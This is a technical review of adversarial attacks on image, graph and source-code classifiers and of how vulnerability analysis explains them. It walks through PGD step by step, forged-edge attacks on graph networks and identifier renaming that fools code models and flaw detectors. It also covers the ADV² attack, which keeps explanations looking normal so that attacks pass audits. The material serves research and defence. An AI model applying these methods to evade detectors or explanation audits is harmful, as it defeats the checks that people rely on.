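# Vulnerability analysis for adversarial attacks on graph data and source code

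## Adversarial attacks on images, graphs and source code: the basics

An adversarial attack deliberately changes a machine-learning model's input so that the model errs, although the correct answer has not changed. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace early cases to 1988 and to the spam filters of 2004. Attacks on neural networks followed in 2013, when two groups independently worked out how to use a model's mathematics to find small changes that make it err. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, give two reasons why images became the standard case: an observer can see at once whether two images look alike, and image data have a simpler structure than graphs or audio.

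Vulnerability analysis examines a successful attack to find and show which parts of the input it exploited and which parts of the model it misled. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, built an interactive system that does this for photographs, where a viewer can name the parts, such as a cat's face or the wheel of a plane. An expert who tried the system suggested extending it to graph data and source code. Whether it can be extended depends first on what counts as an attack on each kind of input.

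### What counts as an adversarial example

Take a classifier f, a function that assigns a label to an input x, and suppose that it labels x correctly. Let S(x) be the permitted set, meaning all the versions of x that the attacker may submit. A changed input x′ is an adversarial example if three conditions hold:

1. x′ lies in S(x).
2. f(x′) differs from f(x).
3. The true label of x′ is still the true label of x.

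A computer can check the first two conditions, but the third needs some authority outside the model, usually a person. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) models this authority as an "oracle" that returns the true label of any input, or marks the input as garbage if it has none. Nobody can program the oracle, so researchers usually keep the change below some small size and assume that the true label stays the same. The formal definition then lists only the first two conditions, and the third becomes an assumption that someone has to check.

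A small change to an image can change its correct label. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten "3" that becomes a "5" after a change to 20 pixels, so a model that still answers "3" is wrong because it ignored the change. They also examined a model that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test digits, to return the original label after any alteration that changed no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On images they made by hand within that limit, the model agreed with human labellers only 12% of the time.

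Attacked images can stop fitting their original labels even under a limit much tighter than the generous 0.4. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best model with a limit of about 0.03, using the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The model got 2,629 wrong, and three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled these attacked images. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters, or one confident human, gave it the original label. By that rule, 727 images no longer fitted their label, and on 39% of them most of the humans made the same mistake as the model.

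That share (about 28%) is not a general rate, because there were few raters and the model under attack had been trained to resist attacks, which tends to push an attacker towards changes that people notice too. Earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on ordinary models fool people only when they have little time to look. Still, the 727 could be identified only by looking at the pictures.

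A better measure of distance would not replace the check either. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure that always places inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different ones is as hard as building a perfect classifier. They argue that, with such a measure, giving each new input the label of its nearest labelled neighbour would solve the whole classification task.

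### Projected gradient descent on an image

A CIFAR-10 image is a grid of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the model receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The usual rule allows the attacker to change every one of them, but none by more than 8. Papers write the limit as 8/255, because they rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. The standard attack under this rule is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference point for the field. It runs as follows:

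1. Add a random amount between −8 and 8 to each number.
2. Run the model and compute the loss L, a quantity that grows as the model gives less probability to the true label y.
3. Hold the model fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each of the 3,072 numbers, the gradient tells whether a slight increase would raise the loss or lower it.
4. Move every number by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
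5. Project: wherever a number now lies more than 8 from its original value, pull it back to the limit.
6. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection onto the permitted set, each round computes

x′ ← Π [ x′ + α · sign(∇L(f(x′), y)) ]

Li and colleagues ran seven rounds with steps of 2/255. For example, the random start might shift a colour value from 120 to 121. If the gradient points upwards every time, the first three steps raise the value to 123, 125 and 127. The fourth would take it to 129, but the projection cuts it to 128, where it stays. A viewer will hardly see a change of 8 in 255, but the model adds up thousands of these changes, all chosen to push its output in the same direction. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on all 8,200 images that their network had classified correctly.

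Li and colleagues call PGD the proven strongest attack among those that use only gradients, but the evidence is experimental. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. The 8/255 limit remains a benchmark setting. The robust CIFAR-10 models compared in *VanillaBench* (2026) have 27% to 64% accuracy under attack at that limit, compared with 82% to 94% on clean images.

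PGD relies on two properties of pixels: a slightly brighter pixel is still a valid pixel, and the loss changes smoothly as the pixel brightens. The inputs to graph and source code models have neither property.

### What a graph model takes as input

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge links a pair of nodes. In a citation network, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. Each paper also has features, typically a row of ones and zeros that records which words from a fixed list occur in it. A common task is node classification, in which a model uses the whole network and the known subjects of some papers to predict the subjects of the rest. Other models predict missing edges or classify whole graphs, such as molecules.

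A graph neural network (GNN) classifies a node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. Xu and colleagues give the formula for one layer of the graph convolutional network, a widely used type:

H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ( Â H⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾ )

H⁽⁰⁾ is the table of word features, one row per paper. Multiplying by Â, a matrix built from the edges, replaces each row with a weighted mix of the paper's own row and its neighbours' rows. W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the weights the model learns, and σ is a simple non-linear function. After two layers, the prediction for a paper also depends on its neighbours' neighbours.

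A toy version with two words and plain averaging shows how an attack can work without touching the paper it aims at.

| Paper | contains "neuron" | contains "enzyme" |
|---|---|---|
| P (to classify) | 1 | 1 |
| Q (linked to P) | 1 | 0 |
| R (not linked to P) | 0 | 1 |
| T (not linked to P) | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the classifier labels a paper "machine learning" if the average for "neuron" is higher than the average for "enzyme", and "biology" if it is lower. Over P and Q, the averages are 1 for "neuron" and 0.5 for "enzyme", so P is labelled machine learning. An attacker then adds edges from P to R and from P to T. The averages over all four papers are 0.5 and 0.75, so P is now labelled biology, although its text has not changed. P was an easy target because it had a low degree, which is the number of edges at a node. If P had had fifty neighbours, two more would barely have changed the averages.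 The new edges also add P to the averages for R and T, so an attack on one node can affect others.

Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, describe the same attack in credit scoring, where a high-risk applicant could hide the risk by adding a friendship link to other people.

### What a code model takes as input

Consider a short function in the language C:

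```c
void copy_name(char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    strcpy(buf, name);
}
```

The function reserves space for 16 characters and copies a name into it without checking the length. A longer name overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit. A model can receive this function in three forms.

The function `copy_name` can be represented as a sequence of 22 tokens, starting with `void`, `copy_name`, `(` and `char`. A syntax tree shows how the tokens nest. The function is at the top, with its name, parameter and body below it. The body branches into a declaration and a call to `strcpy`, and the call branches into its two arguments. A program graph keeps these nodes and adds edges for relations that the tree leaves implicit, such as an edge from `name` in the call back to the parameter that supplies its value. A GNN can then process the program much as it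 would a citation network.

One task is to predict a function's name from its body. Another is to detect security flaws, such as the one in `copy_name`. Renaming `buf` to `title` doesn't remove that flaw, because the compiled program behaves the same. Identifiers, the names that programmers choose, therefore give an attacker a lot of freedom. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) gives the example of a Java function that sorts an array. The model code2vec predicted the name `sort` with 98.54% probability. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` changed the prediction to `contains`, with 99.97% probability.

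### Why the small step fails

In a citation graph, an edge is either absent (0) or present (1). Adding a step of 8/255 to an absent edge gives about 0.03, which the graph cannot represent, and rounding returns it to 0. Tokens are also discrete. A model stores its vocabulary as a numbered list, in which adjacent entries may be unrelated. For example, if `buf` is entry 4,112, entry 4,113 may be `parser`, with no token between them. Yefet and colleagues point out that the gradient with respect to such a discrete input is zero, so step 3 of PGD gives no direction for changing it.

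Attackers compute gradients for discrete inputs by temporarily allowing fractional values. They use the gradient to choose a whole edge or word to replace, make the replacement, and run the model again. They need to rerun the model because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and the replacement is a large one.

The limit on the attack also changes, from a maximum change per pixel to a budget of edits, such as five added edges or one renamed variable. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because a network of 2,000 papers has about two million possible edges and so about two trillion ways to alter just two of them. A small number of edits is also less of a guarantee that the attack is imperceptible than a small pixel change is. Sun and colleagues note that what "imperceptible" should mean for a graph needs separate study, since nobody can tell by looking that a large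 network is nearly unchanged. However, the attack is a short list of whole edits, which a person can at least read.

### What the attacker knows, and when the attack happens

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, as PGD requires. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may include probabilities or just a label. This is often enough for an attack, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. They call access between these two levels "gray-box", such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

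An attacker without access to the target model's weights can also train a surrogate to stand in for it, run a white-box attack on the surrogate and submit the result to the target. This can work because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. Yefet and colleagues defend their white-box assumption on these grounds, noting that an attacker can query the original model and train the surrogate on its answers.

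Attackers outside the laboratory may not use gradient methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing webpages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign that they had used gradient methods. White-box attacks are more useful to defenders, who already have the model's weights and want to know the worst case.

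Attacks differ in timing as well as in the attacker's access. An evasion attack changes an input at test time without altering the trained model, while a poisoning attack changes the training data to corrupt the model itself. Sun and colleagues express both in one formula for graphs, in which the attacker chooses a modified graph Ĝ within the budget to maximise the loss of a model trained on a graph G′. The attack is evasion if G′ is the original graph and poisoning if G′ is Ĝ.

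Poisoning and evasion attacks on a citation network can use the same edit. Most studies of node classification train and test on one graph, which already contains the test papers with their labels withheld. A forged citation is a poisoning attack if it is added before training and an evasion attack if it is added afterwards. The timing matters considerably for vulnerability analysis. With evasion, an analyst has one model and two inputs, and can swap parts between the inputs to see how the output changes. After poisoning, the analyst has two models to compare and must explain how training on the forged data changed the model.

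### Two meanings of "vulnerability"

In research on adversarial attacks, "vulnerability" describes a model, and Li and colleagues also apply the word to single neurons and regions of an image. In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness in a program, such as the unchecked copy in `copy_name`. Papers on attacks against code models often need both senses, because a common target is a model that detects vulnerabilities in programs and is itself vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

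Below, model vulnerability means a model's susceptibility to adversarial attacks, and vulnerability analysis always concerns the model. A security flaw is a weakness in a program that an intruder could exploit, and a flaw detector is a model used to find such flaws. If renaming `buf` made a flaw detector label `copy_name` as safe, the detector would have failed at its task of finding the unchecked copy. Vulnerability analysis would then have to identify the new name and the part of the detector where it caused the error.

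## How vulnerability analysis explains an attack on an image classifier

An attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) slightly alters thousands of colour values, so listing the changes explains little. Vulnerability analysis has to narrow the explanation to a few regions of the image and a few parts of the network.

### AEVis and Bluff

The early systems all dealt with convolutional networks, which were then the standard image classifiers. A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers of filters that respond to patterns. Filters in early layers respond to lines and colours, and filters in late layers respond to parts of objects, such as wheels. In this literature a filter is usually called a neuron. For each image, it outputs a coarse grid of numbers, called a feature map, that records where its pattern occurs.

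*Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced AEVis, a system that extracts a prediction's "datapath", the smallest set of neurons, with their connections, that is enough to keep the prediction unchanged. In an extended version with the same title, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared the datapaths of a panda photograph, an attacked copy that the model classified as a monkey, and real monkeys. The attacked panda's datapath split from the clean panda's at one layer and merged with the monkeys' at another. Working back from those layers, they found that the network had missed the outline of one of the panda's ears and had detected a monkey's face that was not there.

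*Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) summarises hundreds of attacked images at a time. It sorts the most active neurons into four groups: those important for the original class, for the attacker's target class, for both, or only for attacked images. In one example, PGD made a network mistake diamondback snakes for vine snakes partly by activating neurons that respond to blue things, such as blue birds. Vine snakes are green, so this route would be hard to guess from the pictures.

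A datapath is not unique. Cao and colleagues acknowledged that many neurons have similar roles, which makes the choice among them partly random, and they added a constraint to reduce the randomness. Li and colleagues thought extracting paths was too intricate and the results too volatile. In 2023 they proposed a simpler method that swaps one piece of the clean image for its attacked version, runs the model again and records the difference. They looked only at the last convolutional layer, where neurons respond to the most recognisable things and feed almost directly into the prediction.

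### The vulnerability map

Let x be the clean image, x′ the attacked one, y the true class and w the wrong class that the model chose after the attack. Write p_y and p_w for the probabilities that the model gives to these two classes. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on x and note p_y(x) and p_w(x).
2. Pick a pixel (i, j) and copy the small square around it from x′ into x. Call the result x_ij. It is the clean image with one attacked patch.
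3. Run the model on x_ij.
4. Record the fall in the true class, p_y(x) − p_y(x_ij), and the rise in the wrong class, p_w(x_ij) − p_w(x).
5. Restore the patch and repeat for the next pixel.

The recorded falls form one vulnerability map and the rises form another, both the same size as the image. The two maps can differ because probability lost by the true class may go to a third class. The published algorithm subtracts in the opposite order, so a successful patch gets a negative number in both maps.

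The analysis runs the model once for each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and its 1,024 runs took about 3 seconds on an ordinary processor and 0.3 seconds on a graphics card. Larger images need far more runs. Li and colleagues analyzed 266 images of 224 by 224 pixels, which took over 13 million runs and about three hours.

By default, the system highlights the 20% of pixels with the largest changes. This makes the picture easy to read, but a fifth of the image is highlighted even if no single patch had much effect. An analyst has to check the underlying numbers to know how much a highlighted region mattered.

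### From regions to neurons

The map shows where the attack is in the image. To connect it to the network, Li and colleagues compute each neuron's receptive field, which here means the region of the image where that neuron responds most strongly. They enlarge the neuron's feature map to the size of the image, keep the values above a threshold, and lay the result over the image as a mask.

The analysis then ranks the neurons by how well their receptive fields match the highlighted part of a vulnerability map. The score is intersection over union, the area both regions cover divided by the area at least one covers. If the map highlights 205 pixels, a neuron's receptive field covers 200, and 120 pixels lie in both, the score is 120 / (205 + 200 − 120), or about 0.42. Neurons with high scores respond to the places where the attack did the most damage.

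The other ranking ignores location. After the last convolutional layer, a pooling step condenses the feature map of each neuron k into a single number, its activation a_k. The final layer then computes a score for each class c as a weighted sum:

s_c = Σ_k w_ck · a_k

A neuron with a high activation may still have a tiny weight, so Li and colleagues compare the products of activation and weight. They also found that comparing single images gave unstable rankings. They therefore compute, for every neuron, a confidence interval of this product over many images of a class, which appears on screen as a band. With lower and upper bounds L_b and U_b for the benign (true) class, and L_a and U_a for the adversarial (wrong) class, the gap between the bands is

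- U_a − L_b, if L_b > U_a (the benign band lies wholly above);
- L_a − U_b, if L_a > U_b (the adversarial band lies wholly above);
- 0, if the bands overlap.

For example, if a neuron's benign band is 0.8 to 1.0 and its adversarial band is 0.1 to 0.3, the gap is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so the attack suppresses the neuron. If the benign band is 0.0 to 0.2 and the adversarial band is 0.6 to 0.9, the gap is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the attack excites the neuron. The neurons of most interest are at the two ends of the ranking.

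Li and colleagues tried this on their 8,200 attacked CIFAR-10 images, using ResNet18, a common convolutional network with 512 neurons in its last layer. For planes misclassified as cars, the ranking put neuron 476 at one end and neuron 214 at the other. Neuron 476 responded to the wheels of clean planes and to nothing after the attack, while neuron 214 was inactive on clean planes and responded to their wheels after the attack. On cars misclassified as planes, the two neurons swapped roles. Li and colleagues concluded that the network still detects the wheels of an attacked plane but identifies them as a car's. This is their most persuasive case because the same explanation accounts for attacks in both directions.

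### An operating room misread as a clean room

A further test used Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and a wider version of ResNet18. The network classified just over half of 36,500 images correctly. The attack, with the same settings as before, fooled it on 12,298 of the correctly classified images, a little over 60%. Li and colleagues picked one of these, a photograph of surgeons at work, which the network labelled "operating room" before the attack and "clean room" after it. They chose it because its probabilities had changed more than those of any other image, and because the network had mistaken many other operating rooms for clean rooms.

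The two versions of the image look practically identical. According to the vulnerability maps, attacked patches around the surgical gowns lowered the probability of "operating room" the most, while those around the operating table and the surgeons' hands raised the probability of "clean room" the most.

The analysts then examined neuron 169, whose receptive field was among those that best matched the map of falls. It responded mainly to the hands and the table in the clean photograph, but mainly to the gowns in the attacked one. Its response shifted similarly in other images of operating rooms misclassified as clean rooms. Li and colleagues concluded that the attack suppresses the feature around the table that distinguishes an operating room, and makes the neuron respond more to gowns, which people also wear in clean rooms.

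This explanation is plausible but doesn't quite fit the maps. If the attack worked mainly by suppressing the table, attacked patches around the table should have caused the largest fall in the "operating room" prediction. Instead, the gowns caused the largest fall, and the table patches contributed most to the "clean room" prediction. The explanation and the maps could both be right if the patches interact, or if neuron 169 played a minor part in the attack. One could test this by pasting in only the attacked gowns, then only the attacked table, and recording the neuron's activation and the prediction each time.

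### Patches that work only together

Two adversarial-attack researchers tried the system, and one pointed out a related weakness. The map shows the effect of each patch separately, but an attack may depend on several regions at once. Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.95. Pasting in patch A alone lowers this to 0.94, as does pasting in patch B alone, but pasting in both lowers it to 0.20. The map would show only the two drops of 0.01 and miss nearly all of the attack's effect.

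Li and colleagues accepted the point and suggested sampling random combinations of patches and dividing the change among them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) had already done something similar in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, using the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a joint gain. The rule averages what a part adds to each possible set of the other parts. In the example, patch A adds 0.01 to the fall on its own and 0.74 once B is in place, so its share is 0.375. B's share is the same, and the two add up to the full fall of 0.75.

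Wang and colleagues also measure interaction, the difference between the joint effect of a group of changed pixels and the sum of their individual effects. They use it to split an attack into components, groups of pixels that depend strongly on one another and only weakly on the rest. Exact Shapley values are impractical for images because the number of combinations doubles with every added part, so Wang and colleagues approximate them. The exact calculation would be feasible for inputs with only a few changed parts.

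### Requirements on the input

The method relies on swapping patches one by one between the clean and attacked images. The two images have the same grid, so every patch has an exact counterpart and any mixture of the two is still an image. A mixture also stays within the attacker's limit, because no pixel changes more than it did in the full attack. The attacker could therefore have submitted any mixture that the method tests on the model.

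The explanation also relies on parts that a viewer can name. The computation returns only coordinates and neuron numbers, so a person has to look at the highlighted pixels and recognise a gown or a wheel. The expert who suggested extending the analysis to graphs and source code had this step in mind, since instances of those "may not carry much semantics". Li and colleagues believed their general approach of finding critical neurons by perturbation would work on text and graphs. The two views are compatible because a computer can swap parts even if nobody can name them.

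Finally, someone must confirm that the correct label has not changed. Even an attacked photograph may no longer fit its label, as the study by Bartoldson and colleagues showed. A vulnerability map of such an image would highlight the region whose content had really changed, and the analyst would report a weakness where the model's response was partly correct.

Photographs usually meet all three requirements, so the designers of these systems rarely had to discuss them. For graphs and programs, each requirement has to be checked separately.

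### Faithful, readable and checkable evidence

Evidence about an attack is faithful if it shows what changed the model's output rather than what merely looks convincing. It is readable if a person can say in ordinary terms which part of the input it refers to and what happened there. It is checkable if that person can test it, for instance by undoing the change and rerunning the model.

Each value in a vulnerability map is faithful in a narrow sense, because it is the measured effect of one swap. Receptive fields are weaker evidence, because they show where a neuron responds, and a neuron may respond to a damaged region without contributing to the error. In one of the CIFAR-10 cases, the receptive field of neuron 403 shifted from a cat's face to its feet when the attack changed the prediction from "cat" to "dog". Li and colleagues selected this neuron partly because its product of activation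 and weight had hardly changed, so the gap ranking would miss it. But pooling discards position and passes only the strength of a neuron's response to the final layer, so the shift cannot have altered the prediction by itself. The gap ranking, by contrast, uses the numbers that the final layer adds up.

Names can mislead as well. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied networks that represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Such a network has to store concepts as overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. When the network reads off the strength of concept j, it gets

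a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i)

where a_i is the activity of concept i, v_i is its direction, and the product v_j · v_i measures how far two directions overlap. Suppose 20 concepts that have nothing to do with dogs each overlap with "dog" by 0.1. An attack that raises each of them by 0.5 raises the reading for "dog" by 1, although it has added nothing dog-like to the picture.

Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best possible attack on small artificial networks and found that the changes produced by PGD pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.92 or more, where 1 is identical). They found the same pattern in image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer before the output. They argue that superposition is sufficient to make a model vulnerable, but that there are other causes too. Where superposition is the cause, an analyst can misinterpret a map that marks the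 correct region. For example, the patch may lie on a gown even if the network didn't react to anything about gowns.

The experts' suggestions would have helped check the wheel explanation. One wanted to hide the wheels during further training so the network would have to learn other features of cars. The other proposed pasting a car's wheels onto a plane to see how the network responds. Li and colleagues report both as ideas, not experiments.

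The researchers reported guiding each of two experts through cases the team had already analysed, in sessions of about 90 minutes. Neither expert was a co-author, and both liked the system. This is evidence that two specialists found it useful, but it does not establish that the explanations were correct, since a wrong explanation can also be clear and stimulating. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023), a survey of visualisation for machine learning, found that conclusions in the field often rest on a small set of experts and well-understood datasets.

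### Detection without explanation

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual detector as a separate classifier that outputs 1 for an attacked input and 0 for a clean one. Such a detector can be very accurate without showing what the attack did.

Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) built a detector of this kind in *NeuroTrace*. For each input, their software builds a graph of which parts of the model became active and how they feed into one another. A graph neural network then classifies the graph as clean or attacked. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained and tested on the same type of attack were right 96.75% to 99% of the time. Detectors trained on white-box attacks and tested on black-box ones, or the reverse, scored between 96.67% and 100%.

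These are good results, though the attacks could change pixel values by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the limit that Li and colleagues used. Ben Hmida and Khan also did not test attackers who try to evade the detector while fooling the classifier, and they call such a test a crucial next step.

The graph for one small photograph has about 2,330 nodes and 109,000 edges. It comes directly from the model's computation, but nobody can read it, and the detector reduces it to a single probability. An analyst who learns that an image is 99% likely to be adversarial still does not know whether the attack worked through the gowns, the table or neither. Ben Hmida and Khan recommend the graphs for audits and forensic work, where slow processing is acceptable, but somebody would still have to translate them into a form people can understand.

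### Attacks that steer the explanation

An attacker who knows that people will inspect an explanation can attack the explanation too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, demonstrated this with an attack called ADV². Its targets are a classifier f and an explainer g, a method that marks the parts of an input on which a prediction depends. The attacker chooses both the wrong class c and the explanation m that the explainer should produce, and then minimises

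ℓ_prd(f(x′), c) + λ · ℓ_int(g(x′), m)

while keeping x′ within the usual distance of the clean image. The first term is small when the classifier answers c, the second is small when the explanation resembles m, and λ sets the balance between them.

Zhang and colleagues tested two classifiers on 1,000 photographs each, with four explainers that work in different ways. ADV² produced the chosen wrong label in 96% to 100% of cases, about as often as ordinary PGD, and the explanations looked almost the same as those for the clean images. PGD alone changed the explanations enough for anyone comparing them to notice. In another experiment, the researchers tried to make the explanation highlight a randomly placed rectangle or circle. The attack still produced the wrong label at least 99% of the time, with explanations close to the intended shape. Zhang and colleagues infer that an explainer captures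 only part of what the classifier does, which makes it possible to manipulate the two separately.

The finding has held up on other kinds of data. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) shows that an attacker can force a wrong prediction of their choice on time series, including heart recordings, while keeping the explanations consistent enough to pass an audit. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) studies the opposite case in models that combine images and text, where the attacker redirects the explanation while the prediction stays correct.

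One response is to use several explainers. Zhang and colleagues found that an attack built to fool one explainer rarely fooled another, but warned that an attacker could optimise against all of them together. *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (2023) used a random forest, which has no gradients for an attacker to follow, to combine detectors based on several explainers. This makes attacks harder, but the method again mainly detects attacks.

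Other researchers have tried to make explanations stable. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) average an explainer's output over many noisy copies of an image. They can then guarantee, for individual pixels, that no change to the image below a certain size will alter how the pixel is marked. They evaluated this on 12 explainers and five image models. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) notes that earlier remedies either reduced performance or scaled poorly, and tries to achieve the same stability through how the model is trained.

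Stability is a good defense against an attacker who changes the explanation but not the prediction. It may be the wrong goal against ADV², which tries to change the prediction while keeping the explanation the same. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that a very stable explanation can still point to a misleading region. Zhang and colleagues instead retrained one explainer to make its output differ as much as possible between clean and attacked images, and ADV² could then no longer make the two explanations look alike.

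Vulnerability analysis is in a better position than the explainers in these experiments, because it has the clean image for comparison. Zhang and colleagues prove a result that shows why this helps. Integrated gradients, an explainer that adds up gradients along a path between two inputs, can take the clean image as its starting point and the attacked one as its end. The contributions m_i of the individual pixel values then sum exactly to the change in the output:

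Σ_i m_i = f(x′) − f(x), and therefore Σ_i |m_i| ≥ f(x′) − f(x)

If the attack raises the probability of the wrong class by 0.9, the absolute values of the contributions must add up to at least 0.9, so no attacker can make them all zero. Shapley values also have this property, but the single-patch map lacks it, as the example with patches A and B showed. An attacker could therefore spread the change over patches that have almost no effect alone. Even when the total is correct, the individual contributions can be too small to interpret. If 0.9 is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each contribution is about 0.0003. The attacker could probably manipulate the receptive fields as well, since one of the explainers that ADV² fooled builds its output from the same feature maps.

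All of this assumes the analyst has the clean image. A researcher who ran the attack always does, but someone investigating a suspicious upload may have only the attacked version. They can then explain only that one image, which is the situation ADV² exploits.

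## What it means to say that graphs and code lack semantics

The expert who thought that graphs and source code "may not carry much semantics" did not define "semantics". Researchers who study adversarial attacks use the word in three senses, and the remark is true in only some of them.

### Label, behaviour and recognisable parts

"Semantics" can mean the true label of an input. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) equates the semantic content of an image with its category, and that of a node with its correct class. An attack preserves semantics in this sense if the true label stays the same.

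For a programmer, the semantics of a program is what it does when it runs. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two levels. A program's functionality is the output it gives for each input, including effects outside the program. Its operational behaviour also includes how it produces that output, such as the order of the steps and the flow of data. Two functions that sort a list by different methods have the same functionality but different operational behaviour. Renaming `buf` to `title` in `copy_name` changes neither.

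Li and colleagues use "semantics" for things that a viewer recognises, calling a cat's head or a car's wheel "more related to semantics" than lines and curves. The expert was commenting on their system, so probably used the word in the same sense.

An input can have semantics in one sense and not in another. A chemist may recognise every part of a molecule without knowing whether it is toxic, and toxicity may be the label a model has to predict. A programmer can run a program full of meaningless names and see exactly what it does with a given input, without recognising anything in the text.

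If semantics means recognisable parts, the case against extending the image method is:

1. A person can read evidence about an attack only if it points to parts that the person recognises.
2. Photographs have such parts.
3. Graphs and programs do not.
4. Vulnerability analysis as developed for images will therefore not produce readable evidence for graphs and programs.

### What people see in an attacked photograph

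Photographs have recognisable parts, but the attack is usually not one of them. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) notes that a typical adversarial change shows no meaningful structure even when magnified until it is visible. A viewer who reads a vulnerability map recognises the photographed object, such as a gown, underneath the noise. The exceptions are mostly attacks designed to work under many conditions. For example, when an image of a cat is altered so that a model labels it a computer from several viewpoints, it acquires features that look computer-like to people too.

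Li and colleagues go too far in calling adversarial changes imperceptible to humans, given the limit they used. In a survey by Redgrave and Czajka (2025), reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, 330 people each judged whether 50 images of birds had been altered. The images were ten photographs, each shown in its original form and under four attacks, which could change pixel values by at most 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Participants recognised more than 80% of the attacked images at a limit of 8 and most of them at 4, but did poorly at 1 and 2.

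These participants had an advantage because they had seen examples beforehand, knew that some of the images were attacked, and saw each bird several times. People who are not expecting an attack would probably notice less.

Redgrave and Czajka infer from their survey that even untrained people can identify the cause of most model failures at a limit of 8. The survey supports only the conclusion that people can tell an image has been altered, because it did not ask where the alteration was or what the image showed. Many participants could not have confirmed the labels anyway, since the photographs came from a collection of 200 bird species, and someone who can point to a bird's beak may not know its species.

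Elsayed and colleagues tested whether people could still classify attacked images. They designed attacks to fool ten networks at once, with a limit of 32, and showed each image for about 63 milliseconds to 38 people, who had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Of the 35 who saw pets, 29 were less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. The noise might simply have made the pictures harder to see, so the researchers also showed images with the same noise flipped upside down. Twenty-two of the 35 did worse with the attack than with the flipped noise, and the difference was highly significant over all trials with pets.

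Without a time limit, people generally still saw the original class. Elsayed and colleagues add that fooling people who have unlimited time would require a better source of truth than human labels. Most graphs and programs have no authority on the right answer that is as easy to consult as a careful viewer of an image.

### Two channels in source code

Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* that code communicates through two channels at once. The algorithmic channel specifies what the computer does, while the natural-language channel consists of identifiers and comments, which the computer ignores. Human readers use both, so a programmer who sees a function called `quicksort` can usually skip stepping through it.

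The theory describes reading as inference from a text ℓ to a meaning m. For a given compiler and platform, a correct program has one meaning to the machine, with probability 1. A human reader instead forms a distribution

p(m′ | ℓ)

over the meanings m′ that the programmer may have intended. Clear names and familiar constructions concentrate this distribution on the right meaning, and odd ones spread it out. For example, renaming `copy_name` to `copy_name_safely` would leave the machine's interpretation unchanged, but a reader would be more likely to believe that the function checks the length.

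Photographs have no counterpart to the algorithmic channel, so in the behavioural sense code has more semantics than images do. But code does not always fully determine its behaviour. Casalnuovo and colleagues mention undefined behaviour in C as an exception to the rule that code is unambiguous. The overflow in `copy_name` is an example, because the language does not specify what happens when the name is too long. Shen and colleagues point out that a snippet which calls functions defined elsewhere does not determine its own behaviour either. The names of those functions may then be the only evidence of what they do.

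Readers of code rely on familiar constructions as well as names. Programmers overwhelmingly write code in conventional ways, such as `i+1` rather than `1+i`, even where the machine would accept many alternatives. *NatGen* (2022) uses this preference to train a model, which receives code that has been made awkward without changing its meaning and learns to produce the version a programmer would write.

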